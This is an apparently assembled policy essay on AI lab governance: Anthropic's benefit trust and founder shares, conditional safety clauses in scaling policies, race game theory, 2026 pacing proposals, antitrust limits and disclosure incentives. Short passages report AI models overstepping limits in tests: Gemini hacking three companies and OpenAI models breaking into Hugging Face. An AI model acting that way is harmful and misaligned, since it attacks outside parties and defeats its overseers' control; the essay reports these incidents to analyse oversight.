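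In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the kind of result the new rules are meant to produce. The company might have held the model back even without them, since doing so also spared it blame for any harm. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing that Altman later put on hold, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

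Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying the charity's purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict left the restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. A donor's lawsuit is a poor safeguard for a charity's purpose if it can fail on timing after years of argument. The attorneys general achieved more because OpenAI needed them not to object to the restructuring.

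### Anthropic's trust and its founders

OpenAI's crisis alarmed Anthropic's investors and customers, who asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. His answer would reassure an investor who feared the sudden dismissal of a chief executive, but not someone who hoped the company's overseers could stop a reckless one.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's power grew in stages tied to time and money raised. The trust can now choose a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

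Four of the five trustee positions were occupied when the company filed its prospectus in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support this description, although people from outside the field may find it easier to question what insiders take for granted.

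The 2023 design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), its designers called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised concerns about this clause, warning that an agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters didn't intend it to.

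The listing gave the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single Class F share, which also has no economic value. They elect the directors the trust does not choose. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%, so they cannot win a vote the founders oppose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public's vote.

thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such special matters through another class of share, allotted mostly by how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but not against the people it supervises. Founders and staff who were both convinced that a risky release was necessary could overrule it, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how strongly employees may side with their chief executive.

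The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds it, and the employees' shares expire with it. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share lapses, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which slows down anyone trying to take over the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust will therefore be strongest after the founders have left, when their personal motives can no longer protect the mission. That is sensible if the founders distrust their successors, but it offers less protection if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years.

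#### New powers over outside review

A revision of the company's safety policy in April 2026 gave the trust its newest powers. The trust can request outside reviews of risk reports, in public or in private, and it now approves the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. These powers help because the trustees would otherwise hear about a model mainly from the people who want to release it.

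Ordinarily, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the trust. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. In effect, the trustees can veto the company's use of this argument, which is the one a race makes most tempting.

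The weakness is that the board can change the safety policy after merely consulting the trust. The trustees could replace a majority of the directors in response, but they would have to act quickly and be willing to start a public fight.

#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its mission. Anthropic also warned in the filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. It said it might delay or abandon business opportunities, and gave no assurance that it would achieve its purpose. The Los Angeles Times contrasted that last caveat with the document's 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose".

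These warnings have legal value, because shareholders who knew about the mission when they bought their shares will find it harder to complain when the mission costs them money. They are weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do, since lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus. The same filing describes a plan to use AI to build better AI faster, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this, according to thezvi. Anthropic also said that most of its proposals for slowing down depended on the whole industry taking part. Investors who read the filing could reasonably expect Anthropic to hold a model back sometimes but to keep competing.

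Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its safety mission. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock, Rzeczpospolita reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The strong demand suggests that a safety mission need not deter investors, at least while the company is growing very fast. We don't yet know how they would react to a long and expensive delay.

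### Borrowing from independent agencies

Good directors are not enough if they never hear bad news. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In a Lawfare article, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed protecting safety staff further down the company the way American law has protected some government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president needs a good reason to remove them. The Fed also funds itself with interest from its own securities, so Congress cannot cut off its money.

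Caputo used OpenAI's arrangements in 2024 as an example. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board relied on the team and the group for information, although its job was to check the chief executive, who controlled both.

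Under the proposal, the board would have to ratify appointments to these groups, and managers could not freely dismiss their members. The members' pay would come from a separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth. Courts had been turning against similar protections in government, reasoning that they weaken the president's control of the executive branch. That objection does not apply to a private company, which can write such protections into its contracts.

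These protections would probably help the board learn about dangers. A tester who cannot lose her job for reporting a danger is more likely to report it, and the board would hear from someone the chief executive did not choose. She would still need access to the models, computing power to test them and time before the release date, all of which managers control. The board should guarantee these too, because managers could otherwise prevent even a fully independent team from finding anything.

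Pay is harder to fix. Paying a tester from a separate fund does little if she also owns shares that would fall when she delayed a product. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg, but such a fund would not give a safety team the independence Caputo has in mind, because its value rises with the company's. A fund holding cash or government bonds would be better. Safety staff would also have to give up their shares, and the company would have to pay them much higher salaries to compensate.

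Even a company with a well-informed board and an independent safety team has to pay its bills. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. At the end of June 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two to three years of those payments if it had no other income or costs. The company could therefore survive a delay of some months without asking investors for money, but a pause of several years would make it dependent on its creditors and suppliers, whatever voting rights the trust's directors had.

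An AI developer's engineers, customers and investors can all go to a competitor if they dislike its decisions, whereas a bank that dislikes the Federal Reserve's decisions cannot move to another central bank. Caputo accepts that internal protections might not be enough and that companies would still need outside regulation.

### Developers that never adopt these structures

These structures are useful to a developer that wants to bind itself. They can stop a hostile buyer or a future chief executive from quietly dropping the mission, they protect directors from shareholders who would sue over lost profits, and they give somebody a clear right to say no. They matter most when a company's leaders are sincere today but worry about what they or their successors will want later.

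These structures do not restrain developers that have not adopted them. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Both men are as well insulated from investors as Anthropic's founders, but no outside trust chooses their companies' directors. Insulation from investors lets the people in control pursue their own goals, whether or not those include safety. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. A laboratory that wants such a structure may not get one if somebody else owns it.

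McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could reward developers with stronger governance through lighter regulation or preference in public contracts. They also raise the possibility of a federal charter that would let only companies with an approved structure develop AI, and of regulators appointing one or a few directors. Rewards would also attract developers that care only about profit, and such a developer could create a trust and fill it with friends. If a regulator then inspected the company less often, the public would be less safe. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves warn that unusual structures may lull regulators into "a false sense of security".

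A compulsory charter would bind even unwilling developers, at least within the country that required it. The regulator would still have to check that the trustees were independent and learned of dangers in time to act.

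## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that binds itself through its charter still has to compete with developers that have not. It can limit the resulting disadvantage with a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a stated way if rivals do the same or if another stated condition holds. For example, a company might promise to delay its next model if its two closest rivals delay theirs. If they don't, the company is free to proceed, so a company under pressure can make this promise more easily than an unconditional one. But a conditional commitment may give the company an excuse to lower its standards when a rival behaves badly.

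### When holding back pays

Suppose two developers each choose between holding back a dangerous model and racing to release it. The table shows one developer's gains, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both hold back, but a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. This is an assurance game. Each player is willing to cooperate and lacks only assurance that the other will. If $q$ is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $4q$ on average and racing is worth $3q + 2(1-q)$. The developer therefore holds back only if

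$$4q \ge 3q + 2(1-q), \quad \text{which means} \quad q \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

If each developer is 60% sure of the other, both race and get 2, although both wanted the outcome worth 4.

A conditional promise can remove this gamble. Suppose the developers can sign a pact that takes effect only if both sign, and each can see whether the other is keeping it. If both sign, each gets 4. If only one signs, it remains free to race and gets the 2 it expected anyway, so neither developer needs to trust its rival in order to sign.

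Without such a pact, the more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. Suppose it has four rivals that decide independently, and a single one racing would spoil the benefit of holding back. To believe there is a two-thirds chance that all four will hold back, the developer must think each is just over 90% likely to do so.

### When racing alone pays more

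If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the market, racing gives a developer the higher payoff whatever its rival does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, so a pact now works only if cheating has consequences.

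The rival's response can supply them. Suppose that the payoffs arrive every month for a year, so a developer that keeps the pact earns 48. One that secretly races earns 5 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, and 2 a month after that. If this takes $k$ months, the cheat earns

$$5k + 2(12-k) = 24 + 3k$$

This is less than 48 as long as $k$ is below 8, so a response within eight months makes cheating unprofitable. More generally, the response must come within the first two thirds of the time remaining, which is only two months if the race has three months left.

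This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the cheat's advantage disappears when the rival responds. If a four-month head start is enough to win the market for good, others must detect the breach and respond in less than four months. Slow detection also hurts the developer that kept its word. If that developer responds after three months, it earns 18 over the year, 6 less than if both had raced from the start.

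AI companies are hard to watch this closely. Google disclosed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A test that goes wrong is different from a secret race, but rivals could easily take as long to learn about either. Rivals may also have less time to notice a lead, because companies may be able to build one faster. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

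### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Anthropic put its conditional commitments in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy when it dropped its promise to pause. In version 3.4 (July 2026), the commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution to research. The commitments to delay would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but met neither condition, although other parts of the policy would still apply.

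One clause applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A two-month lead would therefore allow about two months of delay, even if the safety problem takes a year to solve. The clause comes close to making a policy of the behavior in the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

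Anthropic promises that if competitors have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. This is the part of the policy closest to the pact in the assurance game. However, the promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, so one careless company near the frontier can release Anthropic from it.

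The remaining clause, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", is the easiest to trigger and requires the least of Anthropic. It applies when one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises of delay covers the situation of most concern in race models, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. If it goes ahead partly because rivals create similar dangers anyway, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Critics can examine that report, but the requirement to write it does not stop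 the release.

OpenAI's 2025 clause instead lets it lower its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the least careful company's safeguards. If we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, a company that had required 8 could drop to 4 after a rival released a model at 3.

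Google DeepMind has no such trigger. Its February 2025 framework said more generally that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This statement is harder to hold Google to, because it doesn't specify how many others must act or what Google will do in the meantime.

| Clause | Condition | Consequence | Effect on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
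| Anthropic: clear lead | No competitor is close to a highly capable model | Delay until the risk is contained | Up, until the lead is gone |
| Anthropic: strong rivals | All relevant competitors have contained the risk | Match them, with delays if necessary | Up |
| Anthropic: better safeguard | One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Try to match it | Up, without a promised delay |
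| OpenAI | One competitor releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | May lower requirements, but not to that competitor's level | Down |
| Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar safeguards | May not adopt its own | Down |

These clauses give a careless company more influence than a careful one. A single careless company can let OpenAI lower its requirements and release Anthropic from a promise to delay, while a careful one can only prompt Anthropic to make an effort. Each developer also decides for itself whether a clause's condition is met, and has a commercial reason to think its rivals are closer, or more careless, than they are. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could judge this more reliably.

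*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal published by GovAI, avoids some of these problems by making a failed safety test the trigger for a pause. When a model fails certain tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, which pause related work too. They resume only after analysing the danger and meeting safety thresholds. A developer that honestly reports a danger therefore does not lose the market to its rivals. The rivals might still resent the report, and a company far behind would probably welcome a pause more than the leader would. The tests would have to be designed so that no company could delay the others by failing on purpose.

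### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace".

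On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the other two need partners. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. He thought "an extra year or two" now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

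Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted that the heads of rival companies responded within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon afterwards, and in the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes contains a date or a number.

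The replies also differed in what they promised. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a product would do little about one of Amodei's two main concerns, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the companies. Altman went further, writing that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He said the company could start on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

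Amodei accepted that China limits how far American companies can slow down by themselves. If they slowed by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. By his figures, coordination among democracies would probably not provide the year or two he hoped for. That would require either Chinese cooperation or a longer American lead. Amodei wanted to pursue both, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

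Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better versions of itself, would be harder still. A full slowdown or pause would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison makes the task look simpler than it is, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

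#### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea within days. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he told a conference by telephone on 14 September that the companies' warnings were "a hoax", and that he asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But he acknowledged a need for some regulation, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*.

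David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they govern. The challenge is fair for steps a company can take alone without much disadvantage, but it is a poor test of sincerity for larger sacrifices, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a developer that would keep a pact has reason to race without one.

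The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" over advanced AI (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But China did not reject every kind of agreement. At a summit in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping called for openness and international collaboration and mentioned a proposed global pact on AI governance.

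China did have reason to dislike this proposal, which would have slowed both countries while the United States kept its lead and its export controls. Mutual restraint is worth less to a country that would have to stay behind. If China valued mutual restraint at 1.5 and a race between the two countries at 2, no assurance about American behaviour would persuade it to join. An agreement would have to offer China something more, such as a share in the benefits of AI that both sides consider safe.

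Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to today's AI. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on verification. The White House took a smaller step in September, when it moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn sooner about incidents in the other, though it would not slow AI development in either.

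### What developers did

Developers had already slowed down briefly before Amodei's essay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Fortune (2026). These pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly without an agreement. But they followed embarrassing failures, and a company has less reason to stop when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

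Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November, is more informative for that reason. The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also between a tenth and a quarter of his estimate of the lead over China. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but that count does not separate serious issues from minor ones.

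Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop future ones. Such a wait limits how quickly each model can help build the next. Amodei's essay recommended 60 to 90 days, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing companies to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

| Wait | Most generations per year | Added to a four-month cycle | Added to a one-month cycle |
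|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12% | 47% |
| 60 days | 6 | 50% | 200% |
| 90 days | 4 | 75% | 300% |

This simple calculation assumes that work on each new model starts only when the previous one becomes available to help. Even so, it shows that a 14-day wait would slow development only a little at today's pace, but much more if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks. Anthropic adopted 14 days although Amodei recommended 60 or more, which may reflect how long he thinks one company can wait while its rivals don't wait at all. Anthropic said it might lengthen the period over time, and it could reasonably offer to do so sooner if others adopted the same rule.

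Rivals also took some steps. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House accord in September. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is nearly the opposite of a commitment that depends on what rivals do. The accord's checks don't limit the pace of development or oblige rivals to match Anthropic's delay.

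It is also unclear how much restraint Anthropic would want if everyone joined. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. In January Amodei had agreed that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits and he believes people can build it safely. If everyone took part, only the first objection would disappear. Rivals don't know exactly what would satisfy the condition, which makes a conditional commitment less effective.

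### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

American companies that agreed to slow AI development together might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a slowdown agreement as a restriction of output, like an agreement between oil companies to pump less. Courts hold some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, to be illegal "per se", without weighing their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harm. The legality of a slowdown agreement would probably depend on which test the court applied.

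Good intentions do little to protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against a boycott by lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, who wanted higher fees and said that better pay would improve their clients' defence. Holland & Knight expects that no safety justification, however compelling, is likely to save an agreement that a court considers a bare restriction of output. This part of antitrust law depends very little on motives, as safety rules are supposed to, but here it discourages a safety measure.

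Legal risk also makes an assurance game harder to win. Let $L$ be the expected legal cost of holding back together, so that mutual restraint is worth $4 - L$ instead of 4. With racing alone worth 3 again, a developer holds back only if

$$q \ge \frac{2}{3-L}$$

If $L$ is 0.5, it must be 80% sure of its rival instead of 67%. If $L$ is 1, it must be certain.

Existing safe harbours would help with only part of this. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Several developers could probably use the act to run a shared laboratory for safety testing. But it generally does not cover agreements that restrict a partner's other research, as a pacing agreement would have to. Companies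 can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down together with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement would be much easier to defend, but it would leave every company free to race. Commitments that each company publishes separately, like Anthropic's appendix, carry less legal risk than a signed pact, though a court might infer an agreement if companies publicly invited each other to slow down and then did so. Companies can also lobby Congress together for a law that limits them all, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

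Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations", or for the government to mediate. Such a waiver would let companies exchange test results and incident reports, which would speed up detection. It might not let them promise to use less computing power or to delay a training run. Those promises restrict what each company makes, so they would need a broader exemption, which would be easier to abuse.

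### The cartel objection

The American Conservative argues that pacing would turn the leading developers into a cartel. They spend enormous sums on training because each fears that another will overtake it, and an agreement to slow down would let them all cut that spending safely. The magazine compares the plan to the trade associations that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression to keep prices high. It also describes railway cartels that lobbied for published rates so that members could catch anyone offering secret discounts. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

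As the railway comparison shows, the monitoring that makes a safety agreement credible would also make a price agreement credible. Customers could suffer if evaluators passed each company's plans to the others, even if everyone involved sincerely cared about safety.

Whether pacing protects the incumbents depends on its terms. Anthropic's own documents partly address the concern that it would. Amodei prefers regulation of all American frontier companies to a private agreement, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A cap on the most advanced capabilities would also restrain the leaders first. A company a year behind could keep improving until it reached the cap, so the leaders' advantage would shrink. Fixed costs such as audits would have the opposite effect because they burden a small company more.

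The argument about spending is weaker for Anthropic in the short run because the company cannot cancel most of its roughly $450 billion in cloud contracts, though it could still save money on later contracts.

Because a sincere developer and a greedy one might want the same slowdown, regulators should focus on the terms of the waiver rather than on motives. The waiver could apply only to models above a stated level of danger, bar any discussion of prices or customers, and expire unless a public agency renewed it. The monitors could report to that agency rather than to the other companies. These restrictions would remove most of the benefit for a developer that wanted higher prices and little of it for one that wanted time for safety work, though both would still save money on training.

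## Rules that make honest reporting worthwhile

An antitrust waiver limited to dangerous models would work only if the government could tell which models were dangerous. The developer usually knows the most about how dangerous its model is, what its own motives are, and what a delay would cost it. A regulator can ask, but a developer that loses money by answering honestly has an incentive to answer falsely or vaguely. Mechanism designers look for rules that remove this incentive.

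### Types and truthful reports

In economics, a party's type is what it privately knows about itself. A developer's type might include its cost of delay, its goodwill and the danger of its newest model. The regulator knows which types are possible, and perhaps how common each one is, but not which type a given developer is.

Good rules can work despite this ignorance. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a paper about AI agents, gives the example of two selfish players sharing a cake. If one cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter does best by cutting equal pieces.

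The simplest rules ask a developer for its type and attach a consequence to each answer. Let $U(t', t)$ be what a developer of type $t$ gets if it reports type $t'$. Honesty is its best choice if

$$U(t,t) \ge U(t',t) \quad \text{for every } t'$$

Economists call the requirement that a developer gain nothing by lying about its type an incentive constraint. There is one constraint for each way a developer of one type could claim to be another, so a rule for two types must satisfy two constraints and a rule for ten types must satisfy 90.

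The revelation principle narrows the search for good rules to those that ask developers for their types and make truth the best answer. Some rule of this kind can produce any outcome that a complicated set of rules produces when developers game it as well as they can. Suppose that under the complicated rules a developer with a dangerous model would hire lawyers, argue for months and end up with a two-month delay. The regulator could instead ask whether the model is dangerous and impose a two-month delay if the developer says yes. Lying would only get the developer an outcome it could have had under the complicated rules by acting like a developer with a safe model, and it had already turned that down.

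The designer loses nothing by considering only truthful rules. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "free lunch". But such rules must leave an honest developer at least as well off as if it had lied, and someone has to give something up to make that possible.

### What a regulator pays for the truth

The classic analysis of this cost is *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982), in which a regulator sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. A simple case with two possible costs and a regulator that cares only about consumers shows how this works.

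Suppose that a firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and that it sells 40 − p units at price p. If the regulator set the price equal to the reported cost, a firm with a cost of 10 would report 20, sell 20 units and make a profit of 200. The following menu is best for consumers.

| Reported cost | Price | Units sold | Subsidy or tax | Profit if the report is true | Profit if it is false |
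|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | Subsidy of 100 | 100 | −200 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | Tax of 100 | 0 | 100 |

Neither firm can gain by lying, so each reveals its cost through its choice from the menu. To get this information, consumers fund a subsidy that leaves the low-cost firm with a profit of 100, and they pay the high-cost firm 30 for something that costs 20 to make. The regulator sets that price high to reduce the sales on which a low-cost firm could profit by pretending to have high costs. On average, consumers gain 250 under this menu, compared with 325 if the regulator knew the firm's cost.

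Audits can lower the cost of getting honest reports. Under the best policy in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), the regulator audits a firm that reports high costs, because that is the report a firm would be tempted to fake, and orders a refund if the costs turn out to be lower. An AI developer would be tempted to report that its model is safe, so inspectors should spend most of their time on developers that declare no danger.

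Few governments would pay AI companies to admit that their models are dangerous. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) shows that when a regulator can't pay or tax a monopoly, a simple price cap is sometimes the best rule. By analogy, one minimum safety standard for all developers may sometimes work better than an elaborate menu of options.

Some menus of options work without subsidies. Suppose a developer can either wait six months for government tests, which costs it 300, or release its model now after depositing 1,000, which it forfeits if the model causes a serious incident within a year. A developer that puts the chance of an incident at 5% expects to lose 50, so it makes the deposit. One that puts it at 60% expects to lose 600, so it waits. The choice reveals only what the developer believes, so an overconfident developer would choose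 the same option as one with a safe model. Forfeiting the deposit also wouldn't undo a catastrophe, so this menu suits harms that people can recover from.

### When a developer will declare a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help people break into power stations. If it declares this, the regulator will order a delay that costs the developer $500 million. If it stays silent, the regulator finds out with probability $p$, and the developer then loses $F$, which includes the cost of any delay the regulator orders at that point. A developer that cares only about money declares the capability if

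$$pF \ge 500$$

This is the earlier compliance condition without goodwill, because the regulator cannot count on goodwill. If $p$ is 0.2, the penalty must be at least $2,500 million. The regulator can raise the penalty to that level, improve its chance of detection or make honesty less costly.

| | Chance of detection | Cost of declaring ($ million) | Penalty needed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
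| Larger penalty only | 20% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Better detection | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cheaper honesty | 20% | 200 | 1,000 |
| Better detection and cheaper honesty | 50% | 200 | 400 |

American penalties are far below these levels. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, companies in the United States had no general duty in September 2026 to disclose dangerous behaviour found in testing that had not yet caused concrete harm. California requires large developers to disclose how they assess some catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even if detection were certain, a fine of that size could not make a developer accept a $500 million delay. Lawsuits and bad publicity also discourage concealment, but they would have to provide nearly all of the deterrent.

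Making honest reporting less burdensome has a drawback, since the delay is there to protect people. The regulator should therefore reduce the burdens that do nothing for safety. It could keep a report confidential from competitors, test the model quickly so that the delay is no longer than necessary, or order rivals with similar models to wait too. It could also promise that nobody may use the report against the developer in court. A 2015 American law already gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that thirty-five business associations asked Congress in November 2026 to extend the law to 2035, saying that the speed of sharing depends on "legal certainty". Businesses would want protection from lawsuits even if it didn't increase sharing, so their support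 is weak evidence that it does.

#### Developers that would rather not know

A duty to declare known dangers can discourage a developer from looking for them. Anthropic's old safety policy created a milder version of this incentive, because concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could be very expensive.

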